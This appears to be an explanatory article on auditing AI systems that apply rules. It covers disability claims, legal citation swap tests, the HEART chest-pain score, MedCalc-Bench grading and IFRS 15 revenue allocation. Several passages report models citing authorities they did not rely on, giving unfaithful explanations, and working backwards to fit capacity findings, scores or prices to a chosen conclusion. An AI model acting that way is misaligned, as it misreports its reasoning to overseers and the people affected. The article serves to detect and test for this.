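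AI models often reach correct decisions on faulty grounds. In an example from *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model is right to reject a claim but cites a missed deadline, even though the claimant had a valid waiver. The correct reason was that the claim wasn't covered. The researchers gave six models the rules and facts for decisions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions they could assess had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. The rate was 24.8% for the best model and 76.7% for the worst.

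An explanation counted as incomplete if it left out a required condition, even if everything in it was true, so not every incomplete explanation relied on wrong grounds. The labels came from software and were imperfect. Human reviewers agreed with 84.2% of a sample of 360.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether seventeen existing evaluator models could spot the gaps in explanations of correct answers. The best ranked a complete explanation above an incomplete one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A scoring model they trained for this reached 69%. An auditor should therefore compare the stated ground with a written list of what each step requires, rather than ask a second model whether the explanation looks complete.

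### Which steps code can run

Code can control the order of the steps, the exits and the exception. Once someone has established the facts, it can also check whether earnings exceed the official limit at step 1 and whether the impairment has lasted long enough at step 2. At step 4, it can compare the weight a claimant can lift with the weight the old job involved. At step 5, it can look up the result for many combinations of age, education, experience and capacity in the agency's published tables. People should write and review this code once, because models that translate legal text into logic for each case tend to add assumptions.

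Other parts require a person or model to classify facts by deciding which earnings count, what a scan shows and what an old job involved. An auditor can compare these classifications with labels from several experienced officials.

In the hardest parts of the decision, officials must judge whether an impairment "significantly" limits basic work activities, whether an unlisted condition equals a listed one and, above all, what the claimant can still do. The regulation requires them to base this last finding, called residual functional capacity, on all the relevant evidence but gives no formula, so two competent officials could read Carl's file and disagree about how long he can sit.

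Software can still protect these judgements by hiding age, education and work experience from the model until it has logged its step 3 finding, since those factors can't count at steps 2 and 3. This is safer than telling the model to ignore them, but medical records mention a patient's age so often that someone would need to check the redaction.

### Exposing a prediction with the steps added afterwards

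The auditor can change one fact in each file and see whether the AI's answer changes. The expected answers below assume that Carl could adjust to other work if he were 35, and that Ruth is at least as limited as Carl.

| Change to the file | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| None | Disabled, step 3 | Disabled, step 5 |
| Age becomes 35 | Disabled, step 3 | Not disabled, step 5 |
| The old job was desk work that the claimant can still do | Disabled, step 3 | Not disabled, step 4 |
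| The report shrinks to two pages with the same findings | Disabled, step 3 | Disabled, step 5 |
| The claimant is now doing substantial gainful activity | Not disabled, step 1 | Not disabled, step 1 |
| Ruth's scan no longer meets the listing | Disabled, step 5 | (no change made) |

If Ruth loses her approval when her age is changed to 35, the system has used her age where the regulation forbids it. If Carl keeps his approval, the system has probably ignored a fact that step 5 requires it to consider. In the last row, Ruth should still be approved but on a different ground, so the auditor has to check which step the system recorded. If it still approves her under step 3, it hasn't applied the listing to the new scan.

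These edits have to be realistic. *PROSE* (2026) describes a way to turn a criminal case into one where the charge fails. A model adds only the facts needed to change the result and fits them to the original people and events. It may not use phrases such as "not guilty" that give away the answer. In Ruth's file, the auditor should change the measurement in the scan and anything that depends on it, without writing that she "no longer meets the listing". In *PROSE*, the same model writes and reviews the altered cases, but in an audit a disability specialist should review the altered files.

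Another test can detect a model that works backwards from its conclusion. The auditor keeps Carl's medical evidence fixed and changes only the physical demands of a job he left before his back trouble began. His residual functional capacity should stay the same. If the model repeatedly writes that he can lift 10 pounds when the old job required 20, but 20 pounds when the old job required 15, the model is probably setting the capacity to fit its conclusion.

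The action log should show that the system recorded the capacity finding before it gave the model the details of past jobs, that it used the same finding at steps 4 and 5, and that the procedure stopped at the right step. A model that writes out all five steps for a claimant with a full-time job may be filling in a template.

### How agencies use AI now

The Social Security Administration has used AI for more than 20 years, according to its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The agency's inventory of its AI systems (Social Security Administration, 2024) describes Quick Disability Determinations, a model that explicitly predicts outcomes. It uses data from millions of past applications to find new claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that officials can handle them sooner.

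Using a prediction to order the queue is compatible with the five steps if someone then works through them. But the prediction could influence the findings, so an auditor should check whether the score, or a "quick" label on the file, reaches the person or model that drafts the decision. If it reaches a model, the auditor can add or remove the label and see whether any finding changes.

Other tools help officials find evidence. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes software that organises clinical text so officials can find the parts relevant to a claim. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists IMAGEN among the systems the agency plans to improve with federal money. Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, reports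 that the agency can now receive some structured medical records within seconds or minutes.

These tools don't decide claims, but they can affect which evidence an official notices, and the regulation requires officials to consider the whole record. An auditor can test whether they do by putting an important examination result on a page that the software doesn't highlight and checking whether it affects the capacity finding.

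Department of Veterans Affairs officials have said that AI won't replace the people who process claims, but one member of Congress said that some staff report getting incorrect information from claims technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* warns Social Security not to cut staff on the assumption that AI can fill the gap before safeguards are in place.

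Outsiders may struggle to get the records that an audit needs. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI to help decide whether to approve some treatments in advance. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government for information about the experiment.

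### Replacing the cited authority

Legal decisions usually name the statute, precedent or clause behind them. Readers often take a correct citation as a sign that the writer used the authority. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether this holds for models by keeping the facts of each case fixed and replacing the authority. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, but ran the largest on only two of the four tasks.

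In one example of the method, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model first judges whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then judges the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 and probably none of Article 3.

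When prompted to name the authority they relied on, the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs, but their verdicts changed much less reliably.

| Task | What the researchers replaced | Verdict changed, main test | Verdict changed when the correct answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The article of the Convention | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The area of law the model had to identify | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
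| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation to look for in the contract | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD, choosing a precedent's holding from five options | The precedent's name, with "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% | Not tested |

An unchanged verdict can be correct. If the treatment described in a prison complaint violates neither article, a model that applies both correctly will answer "no violation" twice. In CaseHOLD, the text around the citation may be enough to identify the holding (the legal point the precedent decided), so a good lawyer might choose the same option with the case name blanked out.

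To avoid the first problem, the last column includes only cases where the correct answers differ, so a model that got both right would always change its verdict. Only 12 of the 30 contracts qualified, and not every model gave a usable answer on all of them. The rate rose for all six models tested, but a third to a half of the verdicts still didn't change. On the two court tasks, the rate rose for three of the five models and fell for the other two.

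Ordinary mistakes could explain the contract results. Suppose a model consults each clause but answers correctly only a fraction *a* of the time, with independent errors. When two questions have different correct answers, its verdict will change if it gets both right or both wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². The most accurate models on the contracts were right 76.7% of the time, which gives an expected rate of change of about 64%. Their verdicts changed in 66.7% of the contracts with differing answers. The least accurate model was right 57.7% of the time, which gives an expected rate of 51%, and its verdict changed in 50%.

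The same calculation doesn't explain some of the court results. Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9% of the human rights cases it answered in the main test, so its verdict should have changed about 80% of the time when the correct answers differed, but it changed only 48.1% of the time. The estimate is rough because accuracy may differ between the two articles, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model often relied on something other than the article it named.

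Some of the changes that did occur may also have had little to do with the law. On the human rights cases, rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Replacing the article with a meaningless placeholder changed 10.0% to 51.7%, and for two of the five models this had more effect than substituting a real article. An auditor who runs a swap test should therefore also reword the original question to see how often the verdict changes when the law stays the same.

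**Limits of the study.** Each condition had about thirty cases, so chance could explain many of the differences between models. The study included no frontier models, and a current commercial system might do much better. Replacing an article also changes the question, since asking about torture is different from asking about privacy. Only the CaseHOLD test avoids this problem, but the models may not have needed the precedent's name in that test. The models also cited authorities because the prompt told them to, so the results don't show what citations mean when a model offers them unprompted.

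### Changing the facts in tort cases

An auditor can also keep the law fixed and change the facts. FACET, a 2026 working paper by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula, does this with US tort cases (civil claims over harms such as injuries from negligence). It tests whether a model gives a factor different weight when the facts behind it change. According to Sadhu and colleagues, the paper found that the weight changed for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones.

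A model may have seen canonical factors, the ones lawyers typically expect in a given kind of case, so often that it gives them their usual weight whatever the file says. If so, an auditor should test these factors rather than assume that any model will handle them. In a disability audit, that means changing the claimant's age and how physically demanding their previous job was, as well as rarer details.

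### What a correct citation is worth

A citation can show that a model found or remembered the right authority, but it is much weaker evidence that the authority affected the decision. In the main human rights test, four of the six smaller models named the right article every time, yet replacing that article changed only 31.0% to 58.6% of their verdicts.

In a study of models that answer from supplied documents, Wallat (2025) found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited. An auditor cannot solve this problem by asking the model which document mattered. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would most change its decision, then tested the answer by removing each document in turn. The model was right on only 26% of questions.

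A court that reviews only an agency's recorded reasons can still give some weight to a correct citation. It can check whether the cited authority is in force, whether it supports the stated point and whether the decision applies it to the facts. But it shouldn't infer from the citation that the authority caused the result. If the AI model cited the wrong rule, rerunning it with the right one could help the court decide whether the error was harmless.

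The agency is in a better position than the court because it can test the system before using it. It can replace legal authorities, change facts and keep the test results for later challenges. Ping argues that a model's explanation should be detailed enough for a person or another model to reproduce the result, at least in theory. An agency can check this by removing the conclusion from a sample of written decisions and asking experienced officials to reach one from the findings alone. If they can't, the explanation is missing something, even if every citation is correct.

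A claimant's lawyer usually has only the decision and the file. If Carl's claim had been denied at step 4 with a correct citation, his lawyer should still check the finding about what he can lift, the medical page that supports it, and the description of his old job. A mistake in any of these could be a ground for appeal, regardless of how the model reached its answer. To argue that the model never used the rule it cited, the lawyer would need the action log and test results from the agency.

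## Clinical decision rules

Clinical decision rules get most of their authority from tests on patients, so a hospital that applies a rule differently from how it was tested can't rely on the published results.

The HEART score is a clinical decision rule that emergency doctors use for chest pain. About 20% of these patients have a heart attack or unstable angina, according to *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*, and hospitals keep many of the others for hours or days to be safe. The score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, the ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors such as diabetes, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7–10 high. In the original study, low-risk patients went home, moderate-risk patients were admitted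 and high-risk patients were referred for rapid intervention, according to *Characteristics and Outcomes of Patients With a Moderate History, ECG, Age, Risk Factors, and Troponin (HEART) Score*.

### How a rule gets its error rate

Doctors in the Netherlands designed HEART in 2006 to be easy to remember, without a formal statistical analysis. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* describes its first test, on 122 patients at one hospital. About 39 were low-risk, and one of these had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within three months. That is a rate of 2.6%, but with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%.

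A second study scored 2,388 patients at ten hospitals, and 1.7% of the low-risk group had an event within six weeks. Researchers then ran a randomised trial with 3,648 patients to test the effect of using the score to guide care. The rate in the low-risk group was 2.0%.

These rates can vary by location. *30 day predicted outcome in undifferentiated chest pain* tested HEART on 3,880 patients in Tunisia because most earlier studies had used populations like the original one. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* (Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reported elevated risk at one urban teaching hospital among patients who scored 3, which counts as low risk. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore check its own results.

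Applying the rule incorrectly also changes the error rate. In one study of several hospitals, 0.99% of low-risk patients and 11.6% of moderate-risk patients had an event. Suppose a system labels 1,000 patients low-risk, but 100 of them should have been labeled moderate-risk. We would expect about 9 events among the 900 correctly labeled patients and 12 among the other 100, for a rate of about 2.1%, roughly twice the published figure. A hospital that gave these patients the published figure would understate their risk by about half, even though the system labeled 90% of them correctly.

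### When a rule binds and when a doctor may depart from it

A hospital protocol can make a rule binding on the hospital's staff, and the protocol's wording determines what they must do. "Calculate a HEART score before discharge" requires the calculation but leaves the decision to the doctor, whereas "admit every patient who scores 4 or more" also settles the decision. An insurer's criteria usually determine only who pays. If an insurer covers a scan only above a certain score, a doctor can still order it for a patient who scores lower, but the hospital may have to pay. In that case, the auditor should check the score against the insurer's version of the rule, which may differ from the hospital's.

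Doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule. *Guideline adherence in surgical decisions for T1 colorectal cancer after endoscopic resection* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied patients who might need further surgery after having an early bowel cancer removed. Their care matched the guideline in 72.5% of cases overall, but in only 65.5% of cases where the guideline recommended surgery. Patients may refuse an operation or be unable to afford it.

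Zeng and colleagues also gave the pathology reports to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and 29 clinicians, and both models' answers matched the guideline's more often than the clinicians' did. They didn't analyse the models' reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether the models applied the guideline's criteria.

US judges must calculate the sentencing range correctly before they depart from it, and it makes sense for doctors to treat risk scores the same way. A doctor who distrusts a HEART score of 3 can admit the patient and record why. Changing the history from "moderately suspicious" to "highly suspicious" to get a 4 would hide the departure. A model could also change the history rating to get the score it wants, since that rating depends on judgement. To test for this, an auditor can change only the troponin result in a file and check whether the model's rating of the history stays the same.

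### The FDA's test of independent review

Device regulation mainly affects the company that supplies the software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains which software qualifies. It must meet all four of these criteria:

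1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a raw ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

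For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the company identify the required inputs and describe in plain language how the software works and how it was validated. The software should also alert the user to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The guidance adds that professionals benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient". In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the criterion, partly because the doctor can't see which information it used or which variables most influenced its advice.

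Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time for a proper review. FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth.

HEART software may therefore count as a device. The FDA gives the example of software that uses ECG reports and heart enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. This software is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. HEART predicts events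 over several weeks, but doctors use it to decide whether someone can go home today, so a supplier should ask the FDA before assuming that its product is exempt.

The guidance is not legally binding, and suppliers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. Meeting the criterion doesn't prove that the software followed a hospital's protocol. A doctor who reviews a HEART calculation sees the basis for the software's recommendation only if the software used that calculation to reach it.

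### Grading each step of a calculation

Many tests of medical calculation grade only the final number. In MedCalc-Bench, a widely used benchmark, a model reads a patient's notes and must give the result of one of 55 medical calculators. For calculators that use equations, any answer within 5% of the expected one counts as correct.

In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty cases from the test and graded each of the other 940 in four parts. To pass a case, a model had to choose the right formula, extract the right values from the notes, do the arithmetic correctly and give the right final answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the original grading to 43.6% under the new grading.

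One patient had a sodium level of 127 and very high blood sugar, with a glucose level of 527. High blood sugar dilutes the sodium in the blood, so doctors calculate a corrected figure:

corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

The correct formula gives 137.2. The model instead multiplied the whole glucose level by 0.016 and got 135.4. The original grading accepted anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so the answer passed despite the wrong formula.

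More test cases might not have exposed the mistake. The two formulas give the same result at a glucose level of 300. With this patient's sodium, the wrong formula's result would stay within 5% of the right one until glucose passed about 1,270. An auditor who grades the formula separately from the result can catch the error at any glucose level.

Wang and colleagues also tightened the numerical tolerance, typically to within 0.005 for an answer with two decimal places. Some of GPT-4o's drop may therefore reflect rounding or small arithmetic errors that fell within the original tolerance. The model is now obsolete, so its score matters less than the grading method, which an auditor can apply to any current system.

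A second language model did the grading. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with medical experts 90.2% of the time about the formula and 88.1% about the arithmetic, similar to the experts' agreement with each other. It agreed with them less often about the extracted values, 78.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 84.8% of the time, so people should check at least a sample of those grades.

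This kind of grading is useful when the requirement is to record the calculation, but it can't show that the written calculation determined the answer. The same is true of any reading of a chain of thought.

### What the benchmark measured

MedCalc-Bench mostly tested whether models remembered the formulas. When Krohn-Grimberghe supplied the rules, one model's score rose by about 30 percentage points, and a second model, GLM-4.7, improved from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases. Detailed instructions on how to extract the values and do the calculation added almost nothing to the scores.

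The first model could run code without being asked to, which may have inflated its starting score and made the benefit of supplying the rules look smaller than it was.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then solved 140 of the 198 cases that the first model still got wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that a model given the rules could score about 95–97%, assuming that GPT-5.2 would also solve every case the first model had solved. In this breakdown, recalling the formula accounts for about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty, precise arithmetic for 5 to 13, and extracting the right values from the notes for 3 to 5.

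Extraction errors are the hardest of these to fix with better tools. Wang and colleagues let models look up formulas and run code. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, formula errors fell by 77.5% and arithmetic errors by 82.6%, but errors in extracting values fell by only 21.3%. Misreadings of a finding's clinical meaning, such as treating "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as no ascites, fell by 26.9%.

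The benchmark's answers, which were calculated from findings GPT-4 had extracted, were also unreliable. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimated that at least 27% of the answers in the original test were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. They had newer AI agents recalculate the answers and asked physicians to judge 50 cases where the old and new answers differed most. The physicians agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the originals 20% of the time. Because these were the most disputed cases, the 20% is not an estimate of the whole benchmark's accuracy.

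Scoring against the original answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Wang and colleagues removed only about 10% of the cases, so some of the remaining errors attributed to GPT-4o may have been mistakes in the answer key.

A corrected answer key can still be wrong for a particular hospital. One of Krohn-Grimberghe's corrections replaced the liver score MELD-Na with a newer version, MELD 3.0. If a hospital's protocol still specifies MELD-Na, a system that follows the protocol would be marked wrong under the updated key.

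### When a finding is missing

MedCalc-Bench treats a finding that the notes don't mention as absent or normal. In an emergency department, a missing troponin result may mean only that the laboratory hasn't finished the test.

A missing finding matters only if it could change the patient's risk category. Software can check this by calculating the lowest and highest scores still possible and seeing whether both fall in the same category. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) gives an example using HEART. If a patient has 2 documented points and only troponin is missing, the final score could be from 2 to 4. A score of 2 or 3 is low risk and 4 is moderate, so the system must ask for the result. If the patient has 0 documented points, the score can't exceed 2, so the patient is low risk whatever the result.

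An AI can get the second patient's category right and still breach a protocol. If the protocol requires a troponin test for everyone with chest pain, skipping the test is a breach even though the result can't change this patient's category. The result could also matter to the doctor because raised troponin can be a sign of a heart attack.

Language models often handle missing findings badly even when they can explain the rule correctly. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) first asked eight models to explain 16 scoring systems, then tested each model only on the systems it had explained correctly. The models were nearly perfect when they had all the findings. When missing findings could change the category, the models gave the correct answer, that the category couldn't be determined, in only 36% to 73% of cases when reasoning step by step.

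Of the 125 errors in that part of the experiment, 102 came from filling in a plausible value for a missing finding. Telling models to say when they were uncertain generally reduced premature answers but made some models too cautious. With that instruction, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 73% to 86% when the category was uncertain, but fell from 81% to 62% when the available findings were enough to determine it.

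### Code that keeps track of unknowns

Vera Zúñiga tested a medical version of the design in which a language model extracts quoted facts and code applies the rule. In this version, the model also marks each finding as present, absent or unknown. Code then calculates the possible scores and prompts the clinician only for findings that could change the category.

The test used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators, including HEART, PERC and the Wells score. In half of the cases, the notes weren't enough to determine the category. A simulated clinician first answered questions reliably. With "noise" added, it couldn't answer 10% of questions, answered 5% wrongly, and sometimes gave a range instead of a number. The table compares the design with three alternatives. The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, which read the notes, asked its own questions and could run the calculator.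 In the other three approaches, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the notes.

| Approach | Accuracy, reliable clinician | Questions per case, reliable clinician | Accuracy, noisy clinician | Answered too early, noisy clinician | Risk category too low, noisy clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code asks only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 87.0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Code asks for every missing finding | 99.4% | 1.78 | 87.0% | 0% | 0.3% |
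| Agent controls the whole process | 99.6% | 0.99 | 83.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Code treats missing findings as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 88.0% | 38.7% | 8.4% |

When the clinician was reliable, treating missing findings as normal placed 8.5% of patients in too low a category. Half of the cases were deliberately incomplete, so the rate in a real hospital would depend on how complete its notes are.

With a noisy clinician, this unsafe approach had the highest accuracy. The accuracy score counted "unable to decide" as wrong, so a system lost a point if it asked for a result and couldn't get it, while one that assumed the result was normal was often right by luck. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have chosen the approach that put far more patients at risk.

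Vera Zúñiga also ran the design on 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category.

| Calculator | Reports that determined the category | Correct category when missing findings counted as normal |
|---|---|---|
| PERC | 90% | 94% |
| Cockcroft-Gault (kidney function) | 88% | 71% |
| CURB-65 (pneumonia) | 49% | 82% |
| Wells score | 19% | 81% |
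| HEART | 13% | 22% |

PERC probably does well because a single failed criterion determines the result, while HEART needs enough of its five items to rule out the other categories. Doctors write case reports to describe interesting patients, so these figures don't show how complete a hospital's own notes are. A hospital could run the same check on a sample of its records before letting software calculate scores from them.

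The main experiment also has limits. Claude wrote the synthetic notes, which may have made them easier for another Claude model to read. The clinician was simulated. Only one physician, Vera Zúñiga, reviewed how the study interpreted the calculators and the assumptions behind the cases.

### If the agent is just as accurate, does the method matter?

With a reliable clinician, the agent made about five errors in 1,200 cases and the code-based design about seven, a difference too small to favour either. On deliberately messy notes, the agent was slightly more accurate (99.8% versus 98.6%), but using a different model to read the notes for the code nearly removed this difference. Vera Zúñiga does not claim that the code-based design is more accurate than a capable agent.

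There is a serious argument against insisting on the code. A validated rule is useful because it sorts patients into groups with known risks, so an agent that puts almost every patient in the right group preserves nearly all of the benefit, whatever method it uses. If the rule is advisory and the hospital cares only about the category, strong results on its own patients could be enough. Rejecting a more accurate agent just to preserve a procedure might make care worse.

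The noisy test weakens this argument somewhat. The agent's accuracy fell below that of the code, and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases, or about 32 patients. The share of patients placed in too low a category rose only from 0.3% to 0.5%, so most of the lost accuracy came from less dangerous errors. But a premature answer can be correct by chance, and a test that scores only the category would count it as a success. The same agent might do worse at a hospital where results are often late.

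The code-based design is easier to defend because it can't declare a category while its recorded findings leave more than one possible. The agent answered too early in 0.2% of cases when the clinician was reliable, but that measured rate could change with a new model version or different notes. The code can still produce the wrong category if the language model misreads a finding, so the hospital has to test how accurately the model reads findings with either design.

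If a protocol or insurer requires the score itself and not just the right category, the hospital may still be able to use the agent. The agent in this study could run the calculator. If the action log shows that it ran the calculator on findings supported by the notes and reported the result unchanged, the auditor has good evidence that it used the rule for that patient. The hospital could also let the agent read the notes and talk to the clinician, but use code to stop it from giving a category until the score is final.

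## Accounting and actuarial calculations

A company that sells a phone with a year's service for 1,200 will eventually record 1,200 of revenue under any method, but the method determines how much it records this year and how much next year. The IFRS Foundation's revenue standard, IFRS 15, therefore prescribes how to divide the revenue. An AI system that divides it another way can still produce accounts in which every total looks right.

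### The five steps and a phone contract

Suppose the company would charge 600 for the phone alone and 900 for the service alone.

| Step | What the company does | The phone contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the contract | Both sides have agreed, the terms are clear and the customer will probably pay |
| 2 | Identify the separate promises | A phone and a year's service |
| 3 | Determine the price | 1,200 |
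| 4 | Allocate the price to the promises | 480 to the phone, 720 to the service |
| 5 | Record revenue as it keeps each promise | 480 on delivery, then 60 a month |

Step 4 normally divides the contract price among the items in proportion to their *stand-alone selling prices*, the prices at which the company would sell each item separately. These add up to 1,500, and the customer pays 80% of that, so each item is allocated 80% of its stand-alone selling price.

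The prescribed method takes 120 of the 300 discount off the phone and 180 off the service. The residual method is a shortcut that leaves the service at its usual 900 and assigns the remaining 300 to the phone, so the whole discount comes off the phone.

Suppose the company delivers the phone on 1 July, its financial year ends on 31 December, and the customer pays 100 a month.

| Revenue | Prescribed method | Residual shortcut |
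|---|---|---|
| Phone, on delivery | 480 | 300 |
| Service, July to December | 360 | 450 |
| **First year** | **840** | **750** |
| Service, January to June | 360 | 450 |
| **Whole contract** | **1,200** | **1,200** |

The shortcut moves 90 of revenue into the second year. Comparing total revenue with the cash the customer paid would not reveal this.

The error can also disappear from annual revenue. If the company signs 1,000 of these contracts every July, both methods give 1.2 million a year from the second year onwards, because the revenue the shortcut delays from last year's contracts offsets the revenue it delays from this year's. If sales then grow to 1,500 contracts, that year's revenue is 1,620,000 under the prescribed method and 1,575,000 under the shortcut. The balance sheet is wrong even when sales are steady. By 31 December each customer has paid 600, so the company should show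 240 per contract as earned but not yet billed, but the shortcut shows 150.

### Choosing contracts that reveal the shortcut

At a contract price of 1,500 there is no discount, and both methods give 600 and 900, so undiscounted contracts cannot distinguish them, however many are tested. Small discounts are also poor tests, because with these stand-alone prices the two figures for the phone differ by only 60% of the discount. At a price of 1,470, the correct figure for the phone is 588 and the shortcut gives 570. A test that accepts answers within 5%, as one medical benchmark did, would pass both.

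An auditor can also change the phone's stand-alone price without changing the contract. If that price rises from 600 to 900, the prescribed method allocates 600 to each item. The shortcut still allocates 300 and 900 because it never uses the stand-alone price.

Another test detects a system that uses the wrong price list. Under IFRS 15, the company must use the stand-alone prices from the start of the contract and must not reallocate if they change later. If the phone's price falls to 500 in October, the allocation should stay at 480 and 720, but a system that uses the current list will calculate about 429 and 771. An auditor needs the price list from the contract date to repeat the calculation.

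The standard lets a company use the residual method to estimate an item's stand-alone price if the company sells that item for widely varying amounts, or has neither set a price for it nor sold it separately. If the phone met one of these conditions, 300 could be an acceptable figure. An auditor who finds a residual calculation should therefore check the sales records before calling it an error. A good pair of test cases would use the same contract with two sales histories, one in which the phone always sells for 600 and one in which its price varies widely.

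A program that always divides the price in proportion can also be wrong. Suppose the company adds a watch that sells for 300 and offers all three items for 1,500 instead of 1,800. It also regularly sells the phone and watch together for 600, 300 less than the total of their separate prices. This is evidence that the whole discount belongs to the phone and watch.

| Item | Stand-alone price | Proportional formula | Correct allocation |
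|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Watch | 300 | 250 | 200 |
| Service | 900 | 750 | 900 |

The standard requires the second allocation if the company also regularly sells each item on its own. An auditor who tested only two-item contracts would probably not notice that a program lacked this exception.

When the figures agree, how much the method matters depends on the audit's purpose. IFRS 15 lets a company account for similar contracts as a group if it reasonably expects no material difference from treating them individually, so for the published figures the standard is mostly an outcome requirement. Its disclosure section on significant judgements adds a record requirement. A company with only undiscounted contracts could use the shortcut and publish correct revenue, but its figures would become wrong when it ran its first big promotion.

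### Judgements that no formula settles

Before allocating anything, the company has to decide whether the phone and the service are separate promises. An item is *distinct* if the customer can benefit from it alone or with other readily available resources, and if the promise to supply it is separately identifiable from the other promises in the contract. The phone and service are probably distinct, since the company sells each separately and neither substantially changes the other. It is harder to decide whether a machine is distinct from software that the seller rewrites for that customer.

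If the company decided that the phone and service were a single promise, spread evenly over the year, it would record 100 a month and 600 in the first year. That is 240 less than the prescribed method gives when the items are distinct, whereas the residual shortcut changes the result by 90. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic could miss the decision with the largest effect on the result.

If the company never sells the phone alone, it also has to estimate a stand-alone price. Suppose competitors charge 600 for similar phones, and the company's own cost of 400 plus a 25% margin comes to 500. Using the competitors' price allocates 480 to the phone and gives first-year revenue of 840, while using cost plus margin allocates about 429 and gives about 814. IFRS 15 lists both approaches as suitable, so neither figure is necessarily an error.

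An auditor can still check how the company reached the estimate. The standard requires the company to consider all reasonably available information, rely on observable prices as far as possible and use its methods consistently in similar circumstances. If the system logged the estimation method for every contract, the auditor could see whether it uses competitors' prices for one customer and cost plus margin for another without a reason.

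A model could also work backwards from a suggested figure. If someone has suggested recording 300 for the phone, the model can invent a stand-alone price estimate of 300, apply the proportional formula correctly and get exactly 300. To prevent this, software can withhold the contract price until the model has logged its estimate. The auditor can also change only the contract price and check whether the estimate changes, which it should do only if the company is properly using the residual method.

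Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a similar separation in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*. They divide accounting work into units that someone can check by tracing or recalculation and units that require a choice between defensible assumptions. If a unit requires a model both to set an acceptable range and to certify that its own figure falls within it, they would split the unit or leave it to a person. The line is difficult to draw. When two people classified 20 invented cases, both placed the case clearly on one side or the other in only 12. The proposal is also untested in practice, so it is not known whether it would improve accountants' judgements.

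### How well language models do accounting

Recent tests suggest that models get amounts right more often than classifications. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) gave 12 models the evidence for 118 real cryptocurrency transactions and asked them to reproduce the entries that seven organisations had posted. On the best of three attempts at each task, the amounts matched 97.8% of the time on average, but the account that carried the main accounting decision was right only 56.3% of the time.

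Choosing the account was hard because a typical task offered 569 of them, and the right one could depend on which trading strategy a payment belonged to or whether another company in the group had sent it. The answer key was what the organisation had recorded, so a model could lose marks for a treatment that an accounting standard allows, or gain them by repeating the organisation's mistake. An audit of method would need an answer key based on the standard and the company's documented policies.

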